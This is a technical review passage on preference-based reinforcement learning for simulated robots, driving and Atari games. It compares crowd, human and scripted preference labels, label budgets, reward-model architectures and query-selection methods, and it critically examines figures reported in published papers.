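The robot tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour. In nine datasets a simulated robot moves forward, in six a four-legged robot tries to reach the exit of a maze, and in nine a robot hand twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Yuan and colleagues tried three learning algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which keep the policy close to the actions in the data in different ways. They also tried two kinds of reward model, a simple network that scores each step on its own and a transformer that takes the preceding steps into account and can give some steps more weight than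 others.

The table gives average scores, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Tasks and algorithm | True reward | Script, simple network | Crowd, simple network | Script, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Locomotion, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
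| Mazes, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Mazes, CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Mazes, TD3BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand, TD3BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

IQL gave the most consistent results, and its average scores with the two teachers were close. With the simple network, scripted labels did better on seven of the nine locomotion datasets, mostly by a few points. Crowd labels nearly closed the gap in the average with a 17-point lead on one dataset, which contains the past attempts of a partly trained one-legged robot.

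On the robot hand tasks, almost all of the gap between scripted labels (53.5) and crowd labels (49.3) comes from the expert hammering dataset. Scripted labels averaged 127 there and crowd labels 91, but the three crowd runs had a standard deviation of 62. Two runs at 127 and one at 19 would produce those crowd figures, so a single failed run may account for the difference.

### The same labels with another network

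With TD3BC and the simple network, crowd labels did worse than scripted ones on all nine locomotion datasets, but with the transformer, the same crowd labels did better on six of the nine. Across the table as a whole, scripted labels did better in eight of the nine rows with the simple network, and crowd labels did better in six of the nine with the transformer.

This makes sense if people respond to events that unfold over several steps, such as a stumble. A network that processes one step at a time can't easily connect a person's choice to such an event. Such a network suits a scripted teacher better, because the script's choice depends only on the sum of single-step rewards.

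Kim and colleagues, who proposed the transformer, found the same pattern in their own experiments. They trained all their policies with IQL, ran each experiment eight times, and used their own human labels.

| Tasks | True reward | Script, simple network | Human, simple network | Script, transformer | Human, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
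| Robot arm (success, %) | 78.6 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

On locomotion, the transformer raised the score by 21 points with human labels and by less than one point with scripted labels. Some of what looks like poor human labelling may therefore result from a reward model that can't represent what the labellers meant.

The transformer does not always help, though. With crowd labels on the one-legged robot's past attempts, Yuan and colleagues' IQL policies scored 87 using the simple network but only 23 using the transformer.

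Some of the scores in *Uni-RLHF* are probably misprints. On the three datasets for the two-legged robot, IQL and TD3BC have the same true-reward scores and standard deviations to the second decimal. Two different algorithms would not produce such a match, so somebody probably copied one set of figures into the wrong column. This affects comparisons with the true reward, but not those between crowdsourced and scripted labels. A second match, on the dataset of the one-legged robot's past attempts, might affect both kinds of comparison. The table lists 64.42 ± 21.52 as IQL's score with scripted labels and the transformer, and again as TD3BC's score with the true reward.

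### Atari games and driving

Yuan and colleagues also compared crowd and scripted labels on five Atari games, using a version of CQL and three runs per game. They report that models trained on crowd labels "consistently outperformed" those trained on scripted labels and performed about as well as models trained on the true reward.

| Game | True reward | Script | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
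| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

The crowd's average is higher in every game, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the lead is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the claim depends on Breakout and Q\*bert. The lead is clearer in Breakout, although the crowd's score there is less than half of the true reward's. In Q\*bert the lead is large, but the scripted runs varied so much that three are too few to confirm it. If the two teachers were equally good, the crowd would still have the higher average in all five games about 3% of the time. The results are some evidence for the crowd, but they don't show a consistent advantage of any useful size.

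The Breakout result is the opposite of what Ibarz and colleagues found in online training, where the contractors' preference for hitting the ball misled the agent. The same bias may do less harm offline, because an offline agent is unlikely to discover a trick such as dropping the ball for an easy hit unless the stored data contain it. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that people notice details of a game that a simple reward function misses. No experiment has tested either explanation.

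In the driving tasks, policies trained on crowd labels matched those trained on the true reward on average only because they did better at the left turn across traffic, where they succeeded 70% of the time compared with 53%. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded more often on a straight road (71% to 62%) and when other cars cut in (85% to 80%).

Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained policies as more conservative and rule-following. In one illustrated left turn, the crowd-trained car stops behind a waiting vehicle, while the car trained on the true reward runs into it. The average speeds support this description only on the straight road, where the crowd-trained cars drove about 8% slower; in the left turn they were slightly faster.

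### Why people and scripts disagree

Kim and colleagues looked at why their own labels so often differed from the script's. In one pair of maze clips, the script chose the clip where the robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped onto its back. In a pair of walking clips, the script's label did not account for a fall. The human teacher chose the other clip in both pairs.

Much of this disagreement was intentional. The instructions told the human teachers to mark down a robot that had fallen over or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. They also told them to mark down a walking robot that was about to fall, even if it had covered more ground. The disagreement therefore partly measures the difference between two sets of rules, and is a poor measure of how carefully people followed the instructions.

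The human rule can predict the final score better than the script does. Suppose one robot lunges forward for a clip of 100 steps, earns 4 points a step, and falls just after the clip ends. Another walks steadily and earns 3 points a step. The script rates the lunge higher, by 400 points to 300. But a fall ends the run, so over 1,000 steps the steady robot earns 3,000 points and the other little more than 400. The script misses this difference because it counts only the points within the clip, while the final score covers the whole run. Yuan and colleagues likewise call scripted labels short-sighted, and this could explain why human labels sometimes do better on a measure that should favour the script.

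The maze example is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues write that the script chose the flipped robot because it was closer to the goal, but they also describe the maze reward as zero everywhere except near the goal. Most clips would then have a total reward of zero. The script's choice may therefore have been arbitrary, in which case human disagreement with it would reveal nothing about human judgement.

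### Whether the same method wins under both teachers

In Kim and colleagues' locomotion experiments, the best method depended on whether the labels came from a script or from people. They compared the simple network, the transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network with a memory. With scripted labels, the LSTM scored highest, at 85.6, and the transformer scored 80.1. With human labels, the transformer scored highest, at 83.7, and the LSTM fell to 71.0. The evidence for this difference isn't strong, because the transformer's low score with scripted labels comes mostly from one dataset on which the runs varied widely. In the mazes and on the robot arm, the transformer scored highest with both kinds of labels.

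*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* compared another three methods. DPPO trains a policy directly on predicted preferences, without a reward model. The other two combine Kim and colleagues' transformer with either IQL or CQL. With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six locomotion datasets, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as they did with human labels, but the CQL version scored much lower.

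The paper concludes that researchers should not treat human and scripted labels as interchangeable. But the order of the methods probably did not change, since the CQL version was already last with human labels. In this case, a researcher using scripted labels would have chosen the right method but misjudged how far behind the worst one was.

### Good scores without good labels

Yuan and colleagues describe policies trained on their crowd labels as "competitive" with those trained on hand-written rewards. A similar score is evidence of good labels only if a policy needs good labels to reach it, and in offline training it often doesn't. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that on many benchmark datasets offline algorithms produce good policies even when every reward is zero, or when every reward has the wrong sign. These algorithms are pessimistic about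 actions that aren't in the data, so the agent learns to stay close to the behaviour that is. If that behaviour is mostly good, the agent does well whatever its reward.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report figures in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that can be used to measure this effect. Their method, VOTP, starts from ten labels per task and uses a video model to extend them to thousands of unlabelled pairs. They tested it with both teachers on seven datasets, with five runs each. They also trained IQL policies on the same datasets with all rewards set to zero. Scores for the four robot arm tasks are success percentages.

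| Dataset | No reward | Scripted labels | Human labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, half expert data | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 | 104.5 |
| Two-legged robot, past attempts | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| Two-legged robot, half expert data | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 | 109.9 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
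| Sweep a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 65.6 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 81.6 |

A policy with no reward averages 54.2. Human labels add 21.3 points to that and scripted labels add 24.5, so by this measure human labels achieve 87% of the gain from scripted labels. Comparing total scores gives a higher figure, 96%, because both totals include the 54.2 points achieved with no reward.

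The two-legged robot accounts for the entire average gap between human and scripted labels. On the four robot arm tasks, four people with no background in robotics provided the labels, and agents trained on them always scored within two points of agents trained on scripted labels. Kim and colleagues provided the locomotion labels themselves. Luu and colleagues call the drop on the two-legged robot slight, but on its half-expert data, the agent trained with human labels scored about 10 points lower than one trained with no reward at all, so the labels seem to have made it worse. With only ten labels, a single unhelpful one is a tenth of the method's feedback.

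The paper's comparison of teachers gives the scripted scores for both the plate and the puck as 57.6 ± 5.4, which looks like a copying mistake. Its main results also give 57.6 for both tasks, but with a spread of 7.4 for the puck, so only the puck's spread in the comparison seems to be wrong.

When Luu and colleagues gave the agent a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step, its score on the dataset of the two-legged robot's past attempts rose from 19.4 to 47.3. These rewards are always positive and a fall ends the run, so the agent probably learned to stay upright to collect more of them. A reward model could therefore gain many points on this task just by giving positive rewards, regardless of the labels it was trained on.

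### Tasks that cannot separate the teachers

Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem and left recordings of expert play out of their Atari data, because a policy can do well on those by imitation, without learning a reward. However, three of their nine robot hand datasets consist of expert behaviour. On these three, CQL scored about zero with the true reward and more than 100 with either human or scripted labels. The algorithm apparently found a learned reward easier to use than the true one, so these scores are weak evidence about which labels were better.

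On four other robot hand datasets, IQL scored less than 7 with crowd labels, scripted labels and the true reward alike. The labels are "competitive" there only because IQL performed poorly with all three. The same is true of TD3BC in four of the six mazes, where no score exceeded 4.

That leaves two datasets on which IQL policies could have shown a difference between the teachers, both for the robot hand's pen task. With the simple network, policies scored 57 and 63 when trained on crowd labels, 50 and 60 on scripted labels, and 78 and 83 on the true reward. The standard deviations with crowd labels were above 20 points, so the two teachers are indistinguishable on these datasets.

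The similarity is odd because *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports that human labels for these two pen datasets contradict the true reward more often than they agree with it. If such labels lead to the same scores as labels that always agree with the reward, the scores can't depend much on the labels. Labels did matter in the same paper's experiments on four tasks with a four-legged robot, where every preference-based method tested got worse as the rate of random errors added to the labels approached 50%.

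The driving results have a similar weakness. For each scenario, Yuan and colleagues recorded 800 drives by a mediocre agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and 200 by an expert agent that succeeded at least 95% of the time. Between about 51% and 84% of the recorded drives were successful. Average success rates with crowd labels, scripted labels and the true reward were 63% to 71%, also in this range, so merely imitating the data might have worked about as well. They do not report results for a policy trained without a reward, which would have shown how much the labels added.

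### One dataset in several papers

Five papers report results for the one-legged robot's past attempts, and those results differ more from paper to paper than they usually do between human and scripted teachers. In the table, all policies were trained with IQL, and all reward models trained on human labels were transformers of the kind Kim and colleagues introduced. One row comes from *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reran that transformer as a baseline for its own method.

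| Experiment | Human labels | Score with true reward | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 500, by the researchers | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization* | Kim and colleagues' labels | 100.5 | 59.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 of Kim and colleagues' labels | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2,000, by a crowd | 97.4 | 22.7 |

The true-reward scores range from 58 to 100 even though they involve no labels, so the spread must come from differences in code and settings and from random chance. Human labels scored higher than the true reward in two of the papers and far lower in the other two.

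The papers also report conflicting results for scripted labels on this dataset. Luu and colleagues found them ineffective even in large numbers and used human labels instead, whereas Kim and colleagues reached 94.2 with scripted labels, their best result on the task. Luu and colleagues left the dataset out of their comparison of teachers, so that comparison lacks the only case where they report that human labels clearly did better than scripted ones.

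Scores for human labels in one paper can't be compared with scores for scripted labels in another. Even within a paper, three or five runs are often too few to detect a difference of several points.

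## How many comparisons a usable reward model needs in games and robot control

People have taught simulated robots to walk, run and flip with a few hundred comparisons, and agents to play Atari games with a few thousand. Researchers chose most of these numbers in advance, so the experiments show that this many comparisons were enough, but not whether fewer would have worked. Theory describes how fast the error shrinks as labels accumulate, but researchers can't use it to calculate how many labels a neural network needs.

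### The square-root rule

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out a simple case. Each option that the teacher compares has d known features, such as a robot's speed and height, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The teacher answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner looks for the d weights that best fit n answers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

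C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² · n) ).

The root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference, measured over the pairs the teacher compared, scales roughly with the square root of d/n, where d is the number of reward features and n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many for the same error. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on how much a policy can lose, so in the worst case no method using the same answers can improve on the square-root rate.

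The constants hide a great deal. C is a fixed number that the proof leaves unspecified, and γ depends on the range of rewards:

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−M) + exp(M)),

where M is the largest size, positive or negative, that any option's reward can have. At M = 1, the factor 1/γ² is 26, and at M = 3 it is 490, so tripling the range multiplies the guaranteed number of comparisons by 19. When one option is far better than the other, the teacher's answer is nearly certain and reveals little about how much better it is.

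For a neural network the bound is almost useless. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for their robots on 700 labels, but it has two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers. The bound is still weak if we count only the 64 weights that feed the output. At M = 1, it then guarantees an error of at most about 1.5 times C, while no two rewards can differ by more than 2. Counting only those weights also treats their inputs as known features, although the network has to learn those features from the same 700 labels.

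Even where the bound applies, a small error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which always taking the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the teacher makes. They simulated this problem 100 times at each of several sizes from 10 to 500 comparisons. The estimation error fell as comparisons were added, but the policy stayed poor. Estimates are least reliable for actions that the comparisons seldom cover, and choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. A policy that lowers the estimates for poorly covered actions avoids the problem, and its shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of n.

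### Budgets that have worked with people

The table lists human-label budgets. Percentages are the agent's score relative to that of an agent trained on the true reward. Where two percentages are given, they are for two versions of the task.

| Task | Labels | Labellers | Result | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly contractors | Usually slightly worse than with 700 scripted labels | 1 | Christiano and colleagues |
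| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Mostly similar to 5,500 scripted labels or slightly worse | 1 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Backflip | 900 | Researchers | Repeated backflips on video | Not given | Christiano and colleagues |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Researchers | Video | Not given | Christiano and colleagues |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | 1,300 | Researchers | Video; succeeds for much of the run | Not given | Christiano and colleagues |
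| Double backflip | 300 | Researchers | Video | Not given | Kim and colleagues |
| Medium mazes, offline | 100 each | Researchers | 95% and 96% | 8 | Kim and colleagues |
| Large mazes, offline | 1,000 each | Researchers | 87% and 44% | 8 | Kim and colleagues |
| One- and two-legged robots, past attempts, offline | 500 each | Researchers | 102% and 97% | 8 | Kim and colleagues |
| Twelve maze, walking and robot arm tasks, offline | 100 each | Researchers | 116% to 117% on average in each group of tasks | 5 | Zhao and colleagues |
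| Five Atari games, offline | 2,000 each | Crowd | 42% to 128% | 3 | Yuan and colleagues |

Nearly all of these numbers are round figures that the researchers chose in advance. The double backflip is a partial exception, because Kim and colleagues gave 100 labels per round, with rounds 10,000 steps apart, and found that three rounds were enough. A reward model that scored each step in isolation failed on this task because it could not track how many times the robot had turned. The budgets for new behaviours may also be low because the researchers did the labelling themselves and knew exactly what they wanted.

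The studies that used the fewest labels trained agents offline, where an agent can often score well without any reward. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report how an agent trained without reward would have done on their tasks, so we can't tell how much of their agents' success came from the 100 labels.

In the large mazes, Zhao and colleagues reran Kim and colleagues' transformer with 100 labels instead of 1,000. Its score fell from 87% to 51% of the true-reward score in one maze dataset and rose from 44% to 52% in the other. Zhao and colleagues' own network, which processes the robot's states and actions separately before combining them, reached 115% and 120% with the same 100 labels. This is weak evidence because the two teams' code and settings differ, but it suggests that changing the network can matter as much as collecting ten times as many labels.

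Other papers take their number of comparisons from an earlier dataset. In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a new kind of reward model on the labels from Yuan and colleagues' crowd. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, and it gives high rewards to steps that resemble those in the preferred segments. It did better than the simple network and the transformer. Testing networks on the same labels can show which one uses them best, but not how few labels would have been enough.

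### Results when the number varies

To find out how many labels a task needs, researchers have to train agents with different numbers of labels and compare the results. Almost all such experiments use labels from scripted teachers. Christiano and colleagues tried 350, 700 and 1,400 labels on their robot tasks and found training on the learned rewards less stable than training on the true reward, even where the average scores were similar.

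For Atari, their text gives the same three numbers, in a sentence that looks copied from the robot experiment. The passage then discusses results with 3,300 labels, and Ibarz and colleagues list the Atari budgets as 3,300 and 5,500 when they compare the two studies. Christiano and colleagues probably used a larger budget too, because they mention a score of 50 in Breakout "with enough labels", and both listed budgets gave about 20.

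Ibarz and colleagues compared game scores as the number of scripted labels increased. They used DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the return of each action, while Christiano and colleagues used A3C, which adjusts the policy directly. None of these agents had recordings of expert play.

| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
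| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In Pong, every budget was more than enough, so these figures don't show the minimum number of comparisons needed. In Q\*bert, extra labels more than doubled the score with A3C, but the DQN score was lower with more labels. These scores are averages of three runs, and the drops in Q\*bert and Beamrider may be due to chance. The gaps between the two algorithms are often larger than the gaps between budgets, so the number of comparisons needed with one algorithm doesn't reliably predict the number needed with another.

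Performance can also level off at fewer labels with a scripted teacher than with people. In Pong, the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues needed very few scripted labels, but with human labels they did considerably better with 6,800 than with 3,400. Measuring this effect with people takes many hours. Ibarz and colleagues tested budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 scripted labels in nine games, with three runs each. That required about 352,000 labels for a single training method, which would take a person some 470 hours at their estimated pace of 750 an hour. With human labels, they tested only the two larger budgets, once each.

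### What raises or lowers the number

The simplest reason Atari games need more labels than robot tasks is that their rewards are harder to represent. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the true rewards are quadratic functions of the reward model's inputs, and a quadratic function of ten inputs has only 65 coefficients besides the constant. In the Atari games, the input is four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the reward model has to learn to recognise a ball or an enemy before it can assign it a value.

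Rewards of very different sizes are a further difficulty, because a comparison does not record how much better one clip is. To learn that one event is worth ten times another, the model needs pairs that connect them, such as a clip with several small rewards against a clip with one large reward, and it finds these only by chance. In the submarine game Seaquest, collecting divers and bringing them to the surface is worth far more than shooting enemies, but the labels did not convey how much more. The agents never learned to surface. (The setup also made surfacing less attractive, because the small penalty for ending a game was worth less than the extra time for shooting.)

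Budgets are hard to compare between papers because clip lengths differ. Kim and colleagues used two three-second clips per comparison, so 100 comparisons contain ten minutes of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' 700 robot comparisons contain 35 minutes, which is only 3.5 times as much behaviour for seven times as many comparisons. Their 5,500 Atari comparisons contain more than five hours. Reported labelling times also need some caution. Kim and colleagues write that most of their sets took at most ten minutes to label, which is plausible for 100 pairs but would leave 1.2 seconds per pair for the sets of 500, less than the length of one clip.

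No number of labels is enough if the clips never show the behaviour that matters for the task. Without recordings of expert play, the DQN agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye with any of the four budgets. When an agent never reaches a reward, almost all of its clip pairs are tied, so a project should spend money on more varied behaviour before buying more labels.

The number also depends on how good the agent has to be. With scripted labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents often passed the first level of Space Invaders but never matched agents trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues trained some agents with 6,800 scripted labels, expert recordings and some automatic labels, and others with the recordings and the true reward. The agents trained with labels did better in Pong and Private Eye, but in the other seven games their scores ranged from 4% (Seaquest)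 to 79% (Beamrider) of those of the agents trained with the true reward. An agent can become competent with a reward model that recognises crashes and obvious successes, but further improvement depends on detecting small differences between similar clips. By the square-root rule, detecting differences half as large takes four times as many labels.

Some experiments need fewer labels because a run ends when the robot falls, which reveals part of the goal to the agent. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings and added a penalty to the true reward instead, so the agent had to learn about falling from the labels. Experiments that keep the endings may report smaller label budgets for that reason alone.

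### Why labels have to keep arriving

The timing of labels can matter more than their number. Agents learned Pong from 3,300 scripted labels collected throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected about 5,000 at the start and none later, some agents learned only to keep the ball in play. They also saw poor results in other tasks when they collected labels only at the start.

Labels from a whole training run can also be insufficient for a different agent. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models, and these agents found loopholes in three of the nine games. Although they started with a finished reward model, they did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had learned alongside their reward models.

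The loopholes come partly from imprecise timing. The reward models' totals matched the true reward quite well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a mistimed reward. During ordinary training, the teacher sees such behaviour as soon as it becomes common, and the next labels correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Anyone planning to train a second agent on an old reward model should therefore budget for new labels.

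Both teams collected labels quickly at first and more slowly later. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robot comparisons from an untrained policy. Ibarz and colleagues started with 500 labels and then reduced the rate in proportion to

5 million / (T + 5 million),

where T is the number of steps so far. Over 50 million steps the rate falls to one eleventh of its initial value. Of the 6,800 labels, about 2,300 arrive in the first tenth of training and only about 1,600 in the second half. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on just the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, nearly half had dropped out of use.

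### Estimating a budget from a learning curve

With a fixed dataset, a project can use the human labels it already has to plot policy score against the number of labels. It fits reward models to random quarters and halves of the labels and to the full set, then trains several policies with each reward model. It also trains policies with no reward as a baseline. If the score is still rising between half and all of the labels, more labels are probably worth buying.

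Online training is harder because each agent needs labels of its own behaviour. A scripted teacher can be used to estimate how performance changes with the number of comparisons, and human labels can then correct that estimate.

1. Decide how to test the final agent and what score is good enough. If no reward function exists, the test can be people's judgement of complete runs.
2. Find a similar task that has a reward function, and train agents on scripted labels with three budgets, using at least three to five runs for each. Shrink every batch of labels in the same proportion, as Ibarz and colleagues did, so that the timing stays the same.
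3. Fit a curve to the average scores. A reasonable first guess is that the distance to the best achievable score shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Suppose agents succeed 60% of the time with 250 labels and 75% with 1,000. Four times the labels should halve the distance, so it fell from 30 points to 15, and the ceiling is 90%. A success rate of 80% would then need 2,250 labels, and 85% would need 9,000.
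4. Check the guess against the third budget. In this example, 500 labels should give about 69%. The square-root rule concerns errors in a linear reward, and a neural network's success rate need not follow it. If the third point is far off, measure more budgets instead of extrapolating.
5. Allow for human error. If workers make random mistakes on 10% of pairs, the 2,250 labels become about 3,500, which would cost about $42 for short clips at 1.2 cents each. A different standard of judgement among the workers could change the number in ways that a script can't predict.
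6. Buy the labels in rounds and test the agent after each one. If the predicted reward rises while people judge the behaviour to be getting worse, spend the next round on the agent's most recent clips. If several rounds bring no improvement, look at the clip length, the variety of behaviour and the reward model before buying more labels.

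## Methods that reduce the number of human labels

Researchers can reduce the number of human labels by asking about more informative pairs, showing the teacher more varied behaviour, or having a program label most of the pairs. In experiments with scripted teachers, some of these methods cut the number of labels by half or much more. There is less evidence from human teachers. Asking about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain has given mixed results with both scripted and human teachers.

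### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Disagreement sampling trains several reward models and picks the pairs on which their predictions vary most. Entropy sampling picks the pairs for which the predicted probability is closest to 50%. Suppose three models predict probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that the teacher prefers A to B in one pair, and all three predict 0.5 for another pair. Entropy sampling rates the pairs equally because the average prediction is 0.5 for both, although the second pair may be a tie. Disagreement sampling picks the first pair, where the label is informative because either answer will contradict one of the models.

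Yuan and colleagues tested each method with 100 new crowdsourced labels. For disagreement sampling, they fitted the reward models to labels for 20 random pairs, then collected labels for the 40 pairs with the highest variance. They then refitted the models and collected 40 more labels. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
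|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 46.95 ± 11.91 | 64.43 ± 6.57 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |
| One-legged robot, past attempts | 42.75 ± 5.27 | 63.28 ± 8.58 | 44.53 ± 6.83 |

The maze result may come from a copying error. The score and standard deviation for random sampling are identical to those the paper lists for another algorithm, CQL, in the same maze, and the figures for entropy sampling are identical to those for IQL with the main set of crowd labels. The figures for the one-legged robot are not duplicated in this way. On that task, disagreement sampling scored about 20 points higher than random sampling, while entropy sampling gained almost nothing. The same type of reward model led to a score of 87 with the main set of 2,000 crowd labels, so choosing the 100 pairs by disagreement made up nearly half of the difference in score between 100 random labels and 2,000.

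Results with scripted labels are less consistent. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling impaired performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing pairs at random because disagreement sampling did not improve results on Atari games and slowed reward model updates. Lee and colleagues tested several methods on the four-legged robot, with ten runs each, and found that disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Picking pairs that cover the widest range of behaviour did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. They also tried asking more questions early or late in training, but neither schedule brought a large gain on most tasks.

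*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines query selection with feedback from a crowd of four simulated trainers, who judge single actions as right or wrong and are correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agent also receives the environment's own reward. After each episode, the system asks about the actions it is least sure are optimal and estimates each trainer's reliability from the answers. The method builds on a formula in which a "right" from a trainer with reliability C multiplies an action's weight by C / (1 − C). This factor is 9 for the best trainer and 0.43 for the worst, so a "right" from a trainer who is usually wrong counts against the action.

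The gain over random questions depended on the task. In a simulation of insulin dosing for three diabetes patients, asking about uncertain actions raised the share of time with healthy blood sugar from 50% to 54%, from 70% to 76% and from 80% to 89%. In a taxi game it made no difference. On maps of a frozen lake, it improved a measure of learning speed by 6% when there were many safe routes and by 38% when there was hardly any choice of route. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes work, the system is often uncertain between equally good actions, and feedback on those helps little. Entropy sampling has the same weakness with tied pairs.

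### PEBBLE: exploring first and rescoring old experience

Query selection can only choose from behaviour the agent has already produced, and a random policy produces similar clips. PEBBLE's exploration period gives the teacher more varied clips from the first question. During this period, the agent earns a bonus for increasing the entropy of the states it visits, which is highest when it spends equal time in each.

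PEBBLE then follows the usual loop of comparing, fitting and training. Each time the reward model changes, it also recalculates the reward of every step the agent has stored, so each new label affects the agent's whole history. Otherwise the stored rewards would come from a mixture of old and new reward models. If the first model gave a lunge 0.8 points and the current one gives it 0.1, the agent would keep learning to lunge from the outdated score.

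Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration period as PEBBLE, so PEBBLE's lead in their comparison using scripted teachers comes from the way it learns from stored experience. The comparison does not measure how many labels exploration saves.

Yuan and colleagues used PEBBLE's approach with human annotators to teach a simulated two-legged robot to do repeated front flips. The robot first explored for 20,000 steps, after which the system sent annotators 20 random pairs every 10,000 steps. They answered while training continued, and the system refitted the reward model after every 50 answers. The robot learned the flips from 200 human labels. Christiano and colleagues used 900 for a backflip, but the robots differ, and Yuan and colleagues did not train a robot without the exploration period for comparison.

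### Demonstrations

A person can also provide the varied behaviour by showing the agent how to do the task. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons.

1. An expert plays three to nine episodes of the game, and the agent learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The imitating agent plays, and the system takes a first batch of pairs from its play. These clips already show some skill.
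3. In some experiments, the system also pairs each of these clips with a random clip from the recordings and labels the expert's clip as better. This produces two extra labels for every pair in the batch.
4. The agent trains on the reward model and keeps the recordings in its memory throughout. An extra term in its training favours the expert's actions.

They tested four label budgets. The hours in the table assume their estimated pace of 750 labels an hour.

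| Total labels | First batch | Automatic labels | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 500 | 1,000 | 9.1 |
| 3,400 | 250 | 500 | 4.5 |
| 1,700 | 125 | 250 | 2.3 |
| 1,133 | 83 | 167 | 1.5 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given performance. But every run without demonstrations used scripted labels, so this is an estimate of the time people would save.

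The recordings take little time to make. At the 15 steps per second that the researchers assume, they last from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, agents trained with recordings and 1,133 labels did better than agents trained with 6,800 labels and no recordings. The agents with recordings required 2.9 hours of human work, including the expert's time, and the others required 9.1 hours. An expert's hour may cost more than a contractor's, but a project may not need all the recordings. A fifth of them, typically one episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

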